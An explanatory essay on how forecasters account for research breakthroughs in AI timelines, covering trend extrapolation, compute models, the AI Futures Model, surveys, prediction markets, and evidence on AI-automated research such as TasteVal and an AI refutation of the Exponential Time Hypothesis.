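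The fairest test would be to keep a model fixed for several years while companies improve the products and procedures around it. If users kept getting much more out of the model, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about where most of the unused value lies. If the gains soon stopped and resumed only with a new model, that would favour Patel. Most companies switch models too often to run this test, but those that run an open-weight model on their own computers can keep it unchanged for as long as they like.

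## How forecasters put breakthroughs into their predictions

A forecast for 2030 has to allow for ideas that nobody has had yet. Most forecasters use an average past rate of progress, which includes the effects of past breakthroughs, and assume that the coming years will bring a similar mixture of large and small ideas. A forecaster can instead treat a breakthrough as a separate event with its own probability. Both methods can produce the same median date, but only the second shows how much the forecast depends on a breakthrough.

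### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to extend a line through past results, and the forecast depends heavily on where the line starts. METR's time horizons would grow 116-fold in four years if they doubled every seven months, their long-run pace, but 4,096-fold if they doubled every four months, roughly the pace since companies expanded reinforcement learning.

The longer trend includes the arrival of reasoning models, so extending it assumes that changes of that size will continue at about the same rate. The faster trend covers mostly progress after that change, so extending it assumes that the current paradigm will keep delivering or that a replacement will arrive in time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* suggests a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. By that rule, as of late 2026, a trend that began in 2019 should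 last until about 2034, and one that began in 2024 only until about 2029.

In a late-2025 forecast for Redwood Research, Greenblatt warned against adding expected breakthroughs on top of a trend, because the trend already includes some substantial advances. A new idea would push progress above the trend only if it were better than the ones that usually arrive.

Scenarios have a related weakness. Eli Lifland helped write AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI far surpasses human abilities by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland points out that a writer who always picks the likeliest next step will leave out rare events. An event with a 3% chance each month would never appear in such a story, although it has a 77% chance of happening at least once in four years. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably contained too few surprises, but adds that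 each additional one would have given critics an unlikely detail to attack.

### Compute-based models with smooth efficiency gains

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used the human brain to estimate R, the compute needed to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. By transformative, she meant having at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The AI becomes possible when

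C × S ≥ R,

where C is the compute used in the largest training run and S is how much more efficient training has become since 2020.

Suppose R is 10³⁶ FLOP, the median requirement for human-level AI in a later model by Tom Davidson. A frontier run in early 2024 used about 10²⁵ FLOP, and efficiency gains of 3× a year since 2020 make that equivalent to about 8 × 10²⁶. If compute keeps growing 5× a year, and new ideas, large and small, together keep raising efficiency 3× a year, then effective compute grows 15× a year. It reaches R in late 2031, or in mid-2027 if R is only 10³¹ FLOP.

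Cotra's framework also lets a forecaster assign some probability to R being infinite with today's ideas, meaning that no amount of compute would be enough without new ones. If that probability is 10%, the chance of transformative AI never rises above 90%, however large training runs become. The framework therefore avoids assuming that scale must eventually work, but it doesn't allow for someone finding the missing idea later, say in 2032.

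Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE replaced the constant rate of efficiency improvement with one that depends on research. More research spending produces faster progress, and AI systems contribute more as they learn to do more of the research. Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them. If effective compute grows 15× a year, that increase takes 3.4 years, or less if AI speeds up the research.

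According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Cotra's median was 2050, Davidson's settings gave 2040 and GATE's give 2034. Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with recent data, because compute and efficiency have both grown faster than expected. The earlier dates don't show whether this faster growth came from a few breakthroughs or many refinements.

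### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues built the AI Futures Model to predict when AI will automate AI research and what will happen next. Its core is three equations:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

effective compute = training compute × S

Experiment throughput is how much experimental work a company gets done. It depends on coding labour, L, and the compute set aside for experiments, K:

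throughput = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α sets the relative importance of compute, and both inputs already include diminishing returns. In the late-2025 version, ten times as many coders working in parallel counted as only about three times as much labour. The exponent ρ is about −0.155, and because it is negative, plenty of one input can't fully make up for a shortage of the other, so even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only to a certain point. The modellers' 90% interval for that maximum speed-up runs from 2× to 201×, so they are very unsure how soon a shortage of chips would hold the research back.

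Research taste multiplies the value of each experiment. The median researcher's taste is 1, and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is 3.7. As effective compute grows, AI systems can do more of the coding and their taste improves. Both changes increase research effort, which raises S and, in turn, further increases effective compute.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing the middle equation by S gives the growth rate of efficiency:

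growth rate = S^(−β) × research effort

If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless research effort also doubles. In the long run, efficiency then grows as fast as research effort. If β is 2, research effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

The model has no separate term for a breakthrough. A company with better research taste finds more valuable ideas, but they arrive in a smooth flow. If one idea made training ten times as efficient overnight, with β at 1 and research effort unchanged, the equation would make further growth a tenth as fast, as if the company had used up years of future ideas at once. Some breakthroughs may work like that, but progress was faster after reasoning models arrived, probably because the new method had many easy improvements left to find.

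The mid-2026 version of the model added a delay between finding a better training method and benefiting from it, because the method doesn't help users or automated research until the company trains a new model with it. This delay made very fast progress after full automation of coding less likely. It also applies to breakthroughs, which is one reason even a sudden discovery may look gradual from outside.

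### The 2026 anchors

The modellers still need to know how much effective compute it takes to automate coding. They define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. The original version of the model extrapolated time horizons to a guessed threshold. But nobody knows how long the horizon needs to be, and Kokotajlo wondered whether it was one month or 100 years.

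In 2026 the team added two other anchors, revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers at the leading companies twice as fast in mid-2026, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20×. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes

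log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings,

and with a doubling time of five months, about 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2028.

The main inputs are uncertain, but changing one at a time moves the date less than one might expect.

| Assumption changed | Time until an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months |
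| An Automated Coder requires an uplift of 32× | 25 months |
| Current uplift is only 1.2× | 33 months |

The 1.2× figure is the upper end of the 1.04× to 1.2× uplift found in a METR study. METR thought this range was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in internal surveys, rising from 1.25× to 4× in seven months. Taken literally, those answers imply a doubling time of about two months. Correcting for Mythos Preview, which was unusually far above the trend, lengthens this to about 3.5 months. Employees may overestimate their own speed-up, but a constant bias wouldn't explain such a rapid rise.

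The revenue anchor links a company's revenue to the capability of its models. So far, revenue at the leading AI company has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is a rougher guide because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute the company devotes to customers.

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three anchors, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence about breakthroughs, because all three extrapolate recent growth. Progress over the next two years may depend on an idea as large as reasoning training, and the uplift record is particularly short, with less than a year of survey answers, so it can't show how often such ideas arrive.

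The forecasters account for possible missing breakthroughs partly by adjusting their model's results by hand. In late 2025, Lifland moved the median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of data. In 2026, another member of the team reduced the model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its chance by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Such adjustments also have to cover other problems, such as bugs in the code, and outsiders can't tell how much of each reduction is for missing breakthroughs.

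Since mid-2026 the team has also made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown by companies or governments would not show that the model was wrong.

### Grading AI 2027's pace

Kokotajlo and his colleagues also check their predictions against AI 2027. By mid-2026 they judged that progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

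The effect of AI on research lagged further behind AI 2027's forecast than most of the other measures. AI 2027 predicted that AI would speed up progress in algorithms by 1.5× in early 2026. The team has since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario, so part of the shortfall comes from a starting point that was too high. The scenario also had the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but there was no sign that this had happened. The team judged the early-2026 chapter on automated coding to be very accurate.

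A pace of 75% measures how fast capabilities improved, whatever the cause. AI 2027 also includes some events that would count as research breakthroughs. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, notes that the scenario has models gaining "neuralese" in March 2027. A model with neuralese would pass a much richer set of internal numbers from one step of reasoning to the next, rather than only words. A forecaster can check that prediction separately from the benchmark scores.

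A supporting forecast for AI 2027 also gave an explicit probability that new science would be necessary. It asked how long human researchers would take to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human researchers, and considered four cases:

- The coder is already good enough (15%, no extra time).
- The missing skills need no more compute to train (25%, two years).
- The missing skills need more compute (30%, five years).
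- The gap is a scientific problem, not an engineering one (30%, five years).

The average is 3.5 years. The forecast then assumed that AI would make research 5× faster at the start of this period and 25× faster by the end, which reduced the time to about 0.3 years.

Lunt objects that five years is a guess, and that a scientific problem could take a month or a thousand years. The estimate is based on the past decade of progress in AI, so it isn't completely arbitrary, but Lunt is right that the precise arithmetic makes it look firmer than it is. The forecast also assumes that the scientific problem would take the same five years as the compute problem, and that AI would shorten both equally. If the missing idea depends on luck, or on a kind of judgement that the AI lacks, the time needed to solve the scientific problem should have a much longer tail.

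### A yearly chance of a new paradigm

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo wondered whether to model new paradigms as "a % chance per year of changing the slope". He didn't build this into the model, but the arithmetic is simple. If breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−λT).

Greenblatt gives a rough base rate for software engineering in his Redwood Research forecast. He thinks breakthroughs large enough to break the trend come closer to once every ten years than once every couple of years. At one every ten years (λ = 0.1 per year), the chance of at least one within four years is 33%. If research runs three times as fast and breakthroughs come three times as often, λ is 0.3 and the chance is 70%.

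Suppose that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is rising by 15 points a year, and that a new paradigm would double this rate. Doubling is a reasonable assumption because growth in the index roughly doubled around the time reasoning models arrived. Without a breakthrough, the score rises by 60 points in four years. If breakthroughs happen once per decade on average, the median gain is still 60 points, because a breakthrough probably doesn't happen in that time, but the average gain is about 70. If breakthroughs are three times as frequent, the median and the average are both about 85.

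A median forecast can be the same whether breakthroughs are impossible or have a one-in-three chance of happening, so anyone planning for an unusually fast outcome needs the whole distribution.

This method can also count the same progress twice. If a forecaster starts with an average rate from before and after reasoning models arrived, that average already includes one breakthrough. The rate of 15 points comes from the period after they arrived, so the next paradigm can be added to it without double counting. The current paradigm could also run out of improvements, which would lower the rate. A new paradigm might then only restore the old rate, so a complete forecast also needs a yearly chance of such a slowdown.

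### What counts as a breakthrough?

The base rate changes greatly with the definition.

| What counts | Rate | Chance of at least one in four years |
|---|---|---|
| An idea that breaks the trend in software engineering | One per decade | 33% |
| The transformer, Chinchilla scaling and reasoning training | Three since mid-2017 | 72% |
| A tenfold gain, if such gains explain all of a threefold yearly improvement | One every 25 months | 85% |
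| A twofold gain, if one arrives each year | One a year | 98% |

Counting three breakthroughs since 2017 slightly overstates the rate, because the count starts with the transformer. A count that started just after it would contain only two.

A rate of one breakthrough per decade is also very uncertain if it is based on a single example. The 95% interval for one event in ten years runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per decade, which puts the chance of a breakthrough within four years anywhere from 1% to 89%. The 33% figure illustrates the calculation, but the history of AI is too short to establish it.

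Forecasters also disagree about whether breakthroughs are becoming more frequent. One commenter on Greenblatt's forecast suggested that more researchers and better AI assistance could bring the next breakthrough in four to six years instead of eight to twelve. Redwood Research argues that breaks in the trend become less likely as the field grows, because the field produces more ideas at once and their total becomes steadier, making it harder for any one idea to stand out.

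A field can make more discoveries while its overall progress becomes more predictable. If it goes from an average of four equally important ideas a year to 36, the typical yearly variation falls from about 50% of the total to about 17%. As Greenblatt acknowledges, this argument fails if a few ideas are far more valuable than the rest, because averaging over many small ideas doesn't smooth out a huge one.

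Tripling the number of researchers may also help less than making the same researchers three times as fast. In the AI Futures Model, effective coding labour grows roughly as the square root of the number of people working in parallel. If the search for breakthroughs follows the same rule, three times as many researchers would find them only 1.7 times as often. The chance of a breakthrough within four years would then be 50%, compared with 70% if they found them three times as often.

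Kokotajlo expects the order of events to matter more than the historical rate of breakthroughs. He considers weak continual learning and poor data efficiency the two most plausible limits of today's methods, but isn't sure that AI must overcome either one to automate most AI research. A company might compensate by letting models learn from everything its deployed agents do, or by building new training environments very quickly. He expects new paradigms to follow soon after research speeds up. On this view, λ is low now and could rise steeply, so a constant yearly chance would be too high for 2027 and too low for 2030.

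### What surveys ask

Surveys rarely distinguish breakthroughs from refinement. A frequently cited exception is the survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published with its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part, alongside a panel of 24 experienced researchers.

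The question behind the 76% figure covered all current approaches, though people often cite the result as a verdict on language models. It was also limited to scaling, which is narrower than refinement. Someone who expects better data and cheaper training to produce AGI could agree that scaling alone won't. The question had no deadline, so the answers don't show when respondents expected the missing ideas. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, just as the first reasoning models appeared, and respondents may have disagreed about whether those models were a current approach.

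The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a panel survey from April and May 2026, gives dates for AGI but doesn't divide them by cause. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other topics, was 2047.

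The date of 2050 is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that panellists won't agree by 2100. Including that chance lowers the probability of agreement by 2050 from 50% to about 40% (80% × 50%). This figure is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

Two experts could both forecast AGI in 2050 for different reasons. One might expect gradual refinement to produce it by then, while the other expects no AGI until a breakthrough in the 2040s. The Institute also asked panellists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, and their answers are more useful here than the dates they gave.

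The panel has been too cautious on nearer-term questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, nearly five years earlier than the median expert expected. One reader pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems, so the score meant five correct answers.

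In the 2026 survey, experts forecast the longest time horizon that AI would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least a 50% chance and another quarter 10% or less. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. That result supports the more optimistic forecasts, but the question would have resolved the same way whether OpenAI had used a new learning method or run more agents.

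Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts more than several years of evidence. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 when asked about machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 when asked about occupations.

### A bet on the transformer

Two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, made a public bet that separates one kind of breakthrough from refinement. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market that copies their bet, the side that favours transformers wins if a "Transformer-like" model still has the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

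That market put the chance at 64%. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) put it at 98%, though with only 19 forecasters. The gap between these two versions of the same question may reflect low participation or worry about the wording as much as different views of AI.

The word "like" leaves room for dispute, because some newer designs replace part of the attention mechanism with another way of moving information between tokens, and certain alternatives are mathematically close to simplified attention. A question on another market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer?*, has a clearer test. A model counts as a transformer if attention layers, including simplified forms of attention, do most of the mixing of information between tokens. A model doesn't count if it relies mainly on recurrence or on state-space layers,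 a newer design that keeps a running summary of the text.

Even a perfectly worded bet on whether transformers will be replaced would miss many breakthroughs. Reasoning training changed the trend in AI progress without replacing the transformer, so a bet on transformers could win even though the paradigm had changed. One trader on Manifold sold a position against transformers, expecting researchers to spend the next few years on reinforcement learning instead of new architectures.

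### Grading forecasts that separate the two

Lunt's predictions for the end of 2027 are more useful than most because Lunt names the kinds of progress to expect. Lunt expected language models to plateau, and most advances to come from memory, reasoning and agency instead of higher general intelligence. Lunt also expected models to stay on task for longer and use tools better, but not to make important scientific breakthroughs except by accident.

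Lunt's argument depends on distinguishing shallow thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, from the deep thinking that finds new connections. Lunt thinks transformers are badly suited to deep thinking because they are wide and shallow. GPT-3, for example, is 49,152 units across at its widest but has only 96 layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row for each token. Lunt accepts that reasoning in words helps, but compares a model doing this to a person who has to write down one word every ten seconds and then forgets everything except the words.

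That comparison overstates the problem. At each layer, a transformer can use what it computed for earlier tokens, so it keeps much more than the text. But it can send the result of a late layer back to an earlier one only through the next token, a limit that neuralese would remove.

With a year to go, Lunt's prediction about discoveries has failed in mathematics, where the proofs of the Navier–Stokes result and the Riemann hypothesis came from deliberate attempts on famous problems. Unless OpenAI and Anthropic have secretly replaced the transformer, these results also count heavily against the argument about architecture. It also looks unlikely that people will generally accept that language models have plateaued, since the leading models improved quickly throughout 2026. Lunt's forecast that AI wouldn't substantially speed up software projects is already wrong for projects with good tests,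 such as the ones Greenblatt tried.

Other predictions are holding up. AI has not fully automated AI research, and no developer has publicly replaced written reasoning with neuralese in a leading model. The prediction about memory, reasoning and agency is partly right, since agents improved a great deal, but it is hard to grade because better reasoning is close to what many people mean by higher intelligence. The forecast would have been much better if Lunt had named a test of general intelligence on which scores would stay flat while agents improved.

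In a late-2025 forecast for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave about a 6% chance that "powerful AI", Anthropic's term for systems beyond Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would exist by early 2027, and he thought this would probably require an algorithmic breakthrough. The METR trend pointed to a time horizon of about three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and Mythos Preview reached that in May.

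Progress therefore ran about seven months ahead of the trend that Greenblatt used. The forecast was clear enough to be proved wrong, but outsiders can't tell why it was wrong because they don't know what caused Mythos Preview's gains.

### Questions that would separate the two

A forecaster can bring the disagreement into the open by asking for three probabilities instead of one. Let A be human-level AI by 2035 and B a new paradigm by 2030. Then

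P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

Suppose two people each see a 50% chance of a new paradigm by 2030. One gives an outcome a 90% chance with a new paradigm and 10% without one, while the other gives it 50% either way. Both put its overall probability at 50%, so they would appear to agree in an ordinary survey. If no new paradigm has arrived by 2030, the first person should drop to 10% and the second should stay at 50%.

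The question also has to define B so that a judge can settle it. Useful versions might be:

- By the end of 2029, will researchers publish a training method first described after 2026 that needs at most a tenth as much compute as the best earlier method, in a test at 10²² FLOP or more?
- On 1 January 2030, will attention do less than half of the mixing between tokens in at least five of the ten highest-scoring models?
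- By the end of 2029, will a leading model learn a new job from one customer over six months, through lasting changes to its weights, and do better than the same model with only notes and a long context?

The question about compute covers a large gain even if the new method keeps the transformer. The one about attention would show whether the architecture changed, but not whether the change helped. The question about learning a job directly tests an ability that models lack, and its comparison with notes prevents a better scaffold from counting as a new learning method. All three questions need to specify who will judge secret models, because companies may not disclose their methods.

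Forecasters can track some useful indicators before a breakthrough happens. Kokotajlo would like a high-quality study of coding uplift every six months, which would give a longer trend than today's surveys. He also wants to compare how much models and people improve as they spend more time on a task. If people keep improving for weeks while models level off after a few hours, and larger models level off at about the same point, refinement probably isn't closing the gap in continual learning.

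Forecasters can also decide in advance how they will respond to an indicator. In late 2025, Greenblatt wrote that if AI made research engineers three times as fast by June 2026 and usually completed weeks-long tasks inside AI companies, he would give about a 20% chance of full automation of AI research before May 2027 and move his median date for it to around mid-2029. Similar commitments about the cause of progress would be just as useful. For example, a forecaster could commit to raising the yearly chance of a new paradigm if two companies independently reported tenfold gains from the same new method, and to leaving it unchanged if the gains came from larger runs.

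## Whether AI-run research favours engineering or new ideas

A forecast that gives a new paradigm the same chance of arriving each year assumes that researchers will keep finding ideas at the historical rate. AI could change that rate before 2030, because models already write most of the code at Anthropic and are taking on more of the related work. If they speed up only the engineering, progress will stay fast until today's methods can no longer be improved. But the next paradigm could come years earlier than the historical record suggests if they also speed up the search for new methods.

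Suppose two teams each have a ten-week project. The first team wants to make a training process faster, and spends eight weeks writing code, one running experiments and one deciding what to do. The second is looking for a new learning method, and spends two weeks writing code, five running experiments and three choosing ideas and interpreting results. An AI that makes coding ten times faster would cut the first project to 2.8 weeks but the second only to 8.2, so a company with such an AI could do far more engineering but only slightly more research into new methods.

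People who expect AI to speed up both engineering and the search for new ideas reply that when experiments take less work, researchers can try many more ideas, including ones nobody would have spent a month building. How much this helps depends on how well small experiments can identify good ideas. Suppose a company has enough compute for five large tests a year, and one idea in a hundred would turn out to be a breakthrough at full scale. If small experiments don't help the company choose which ideas to test, it has about a 5% chance of finding a breakthrough each year, whether it has 100 ideas or 10,000. If better research taste made each pick three times as likely to work, the chance would rise to 14%.

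### How much of the work Claude does

In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index with which Anthropic has tried to measure AI's role in work beyond writing code. The company compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records, using a scale from Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy a solution with nobody involved.

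Claude worked at level 4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

These are the company's own estimates, based partly on ratings by its own models. They don't separate engineering from discovery, so Claude could reach 26% by leading a lot of data cleaning. At level 4, a person still has to find the problem, which is often where the search for a new method starts.

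The amount of code is also a poor guide to the amount of research. Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a lower estimate of about 1.55×. By October, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Those answers came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

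METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve nearly twice as fast is more useful because it measures results. It surprised some close observers. According to TheZvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× this year.

The faster pace seems to have come mostly from people working with AI assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". If so, the pace nearly doubled before AI could do the work most likely to produce a breakthrough. That fits the view that AI speeds up engineering first, though the researchers may also have used the time they saved to develop better ideas. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because Anthropic redacted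 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

### Easy improvements run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot in an orchard. It picks faster than a person but can't reach the high branches. If the robot can reach a share λ of the apples, the share left on the tree is

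λe^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h),

where h is the human effort so far and a is the agents' effort, each multiplied by how quickly that kind of worker finds apples.

Suppose agents can find 60% of the possible improvements to a training process. With agent effort of a = 3 and no human effort, 43% of the improvements remain unfound. Doubling the agents' effort lowers this to 40%, the share that agents cannot find however much effort they make. Adding human effort of h = 0.5 would then reduce the 40% to 24%.

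The nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to reduce a model's training time, has produced both new ideas and engineering improvements. A person developed the Muon optimizer during the contest, cutting training time by 21%, and other developers have since used it in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Two of the contributions from AI systems cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. One replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library, and the other combined two operations on the chip.

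Andrej Karpathy got a larger total improvement from an agent that worked on his own small model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by roughly 11%. Karpathy hadn't found these changes himself, but they mostly adjusted existing settings, and he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well on prompts and scaffolds, where each attempt takes little compute, and worse on pre-training, where it takes a lot of compute to learn whether a change works at scale. So AI should speed up product-level improvements first. Each new model generation would bring a burst of gains as agents became able to find slightly harder improvements, followed by diminishing returns.

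Their model leaves out the way a person's new idea creates many easy improvements for agents to find, which makes breakthroughs more important. Developers spent about two years expanding and refining reasoning training, and agents might do a similar amount of refinement in a few months. Progress would then jump after each new idea and depend more heavily on how soon the next one came.

The evidence for the robot's limited reach dates from early 2026, however, and models have improved a lot since.

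### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests research taste separately from coding. Its eight new tasks cover areas such as choosing pre-training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. In each run, the model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, but can't write the experiment code. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs it. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

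The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. The experts had the same budget and coding model, but couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments.

A model's score is the compute the expert needed divided by the compute the model needed for the same result. If an expert takes all 40 hours to reach a result that the model reaches in 20, the model scores 40/20, or 2×. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3×, with a 95% interval of 1.15× to 4.37×. It refused one task, so its figure covers seven, but scoring everyone on those seven barely changes it. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

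Among 20 models, the best compute ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at getting to a good result. The best result they can reach has improved at a steady pace, doubling in quality every 14.6 months since 2023.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They had another model, Claude Fable 5.0, sort 540 final submissions by how much they departed from published work:

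- *Tuned* submissions followed an existing recipe.
- *Composed* ones combined known parts in a new way.
- *Modified* ones changed the structure of at least one part.
- *Invented* ones contained a part that did not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 was Invented. Nor were any of about 1,600 individual experiments from the most efficient runs, including those that had failed.

The human submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified, so the experts invented nothing either. The tasks apparently reward a good combination of known methods, and 40 hours on one chip may leave little room for anything riskier. TasteVal is good evidence that AI can now direct small engineering projects at least as well as an expert. It provides little evidence about whether AI can invent methods or only refine them, because nobody invented one under these conditions.

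Unlike the search for a new paradigm, each task also begins with a problem that somebody else chose and gives the model a quick, reliable score for checking its progress. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's ratio fell from 1.12× to 0.54×, although a drop of that size could be chance with so few tasks. The tasks also use very little compute. An H100 running at full speed for 40 hours performs about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, some 70,000 times fewer than a frontier training run of early 2024. An idea that helps only in large runs would probably score badly.

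Anthropic also tested Claude on decisions within real research projects. Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This test is closer to everyday research than TasteVal, but a person had still chosen the project's topic.

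Forecasts depend heavily on whether choosing good problems, the unmeasured part of taste, improves as quickly as designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, in which taste multiplies the value of each experiment. The chance that better taste alone would make research speed up faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that both skills improve at the same rate.

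### A new idea that a computer could check

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in theoretical computer science had assumed. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying all the combinations takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods were known, but the hypothesis held that, for some constant δ above zero, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest cases.

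Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An exponent of √n, for example, would mean 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 variables instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Ten days later, OpenAI published its own AI system's refutation, with a proof in Lean.

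This result is hard to dismiss as easy. It contradicts what the field had widely assumed, so the model can't have copied it from a textbook. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which suggests that people had overlooked an idea within their reach, but many breakthroughs look that way afterwards.

The result is strong evidence that language models can do more than recombine what people have already tried. But 3-SAT was a famous problem with an exact statement, and a proof checker can reject a wrong answer with very little computation, so a model can discard thousands of bad ideas on the way to a good one. New learning methods are harder to check, because nobody can prove on paper that one will beat the transformer in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone has to train the model or make a good guess from smaller ones.

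AI research may therefore be limited mainly by how hard it is to recognise a good idea. In some parts of the field this is already easy. A developer can quickly check whether a program for multiplying matrices is correct and how fast it runs, so inventions there could come soon. Architectures and training methods whose advantage grows with scale are the hardest to judge, because small experiments understate that advantage.

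### When only a large run can tell

Epoch AI explains how this could limit AI-run research using r, a number economists use to summarise how well a field turns work into progress. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, AI that does the research can improve itself faster and faster, even with a fixed stock of chips, but if r is below 1, its improvement slows down.

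Estimates of r may be too high because they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. For example, suppose efficiency has doubled four times while total research effort has doubled three times, which gives an r of 4/3. If two of the four efficiency doublings happened only because growing compute made old ideas more effective, research effort accounts for the other two. That lowers r to 2/3 and changes the forecast from runaway progress to a slowdown.

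Forethought uses experiments by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much algorithms would have improved without larger training runs. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient at the scale developers actually used. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, algorithms would have become only 155 times as efficient, with nearly all of the gain coming from the transformer. A million AI researchers with no additional chips might make progress closer to the gain with fixed training runs.

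Finding new ideas also takes compute. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many changes that look good in small models fail in large ones.

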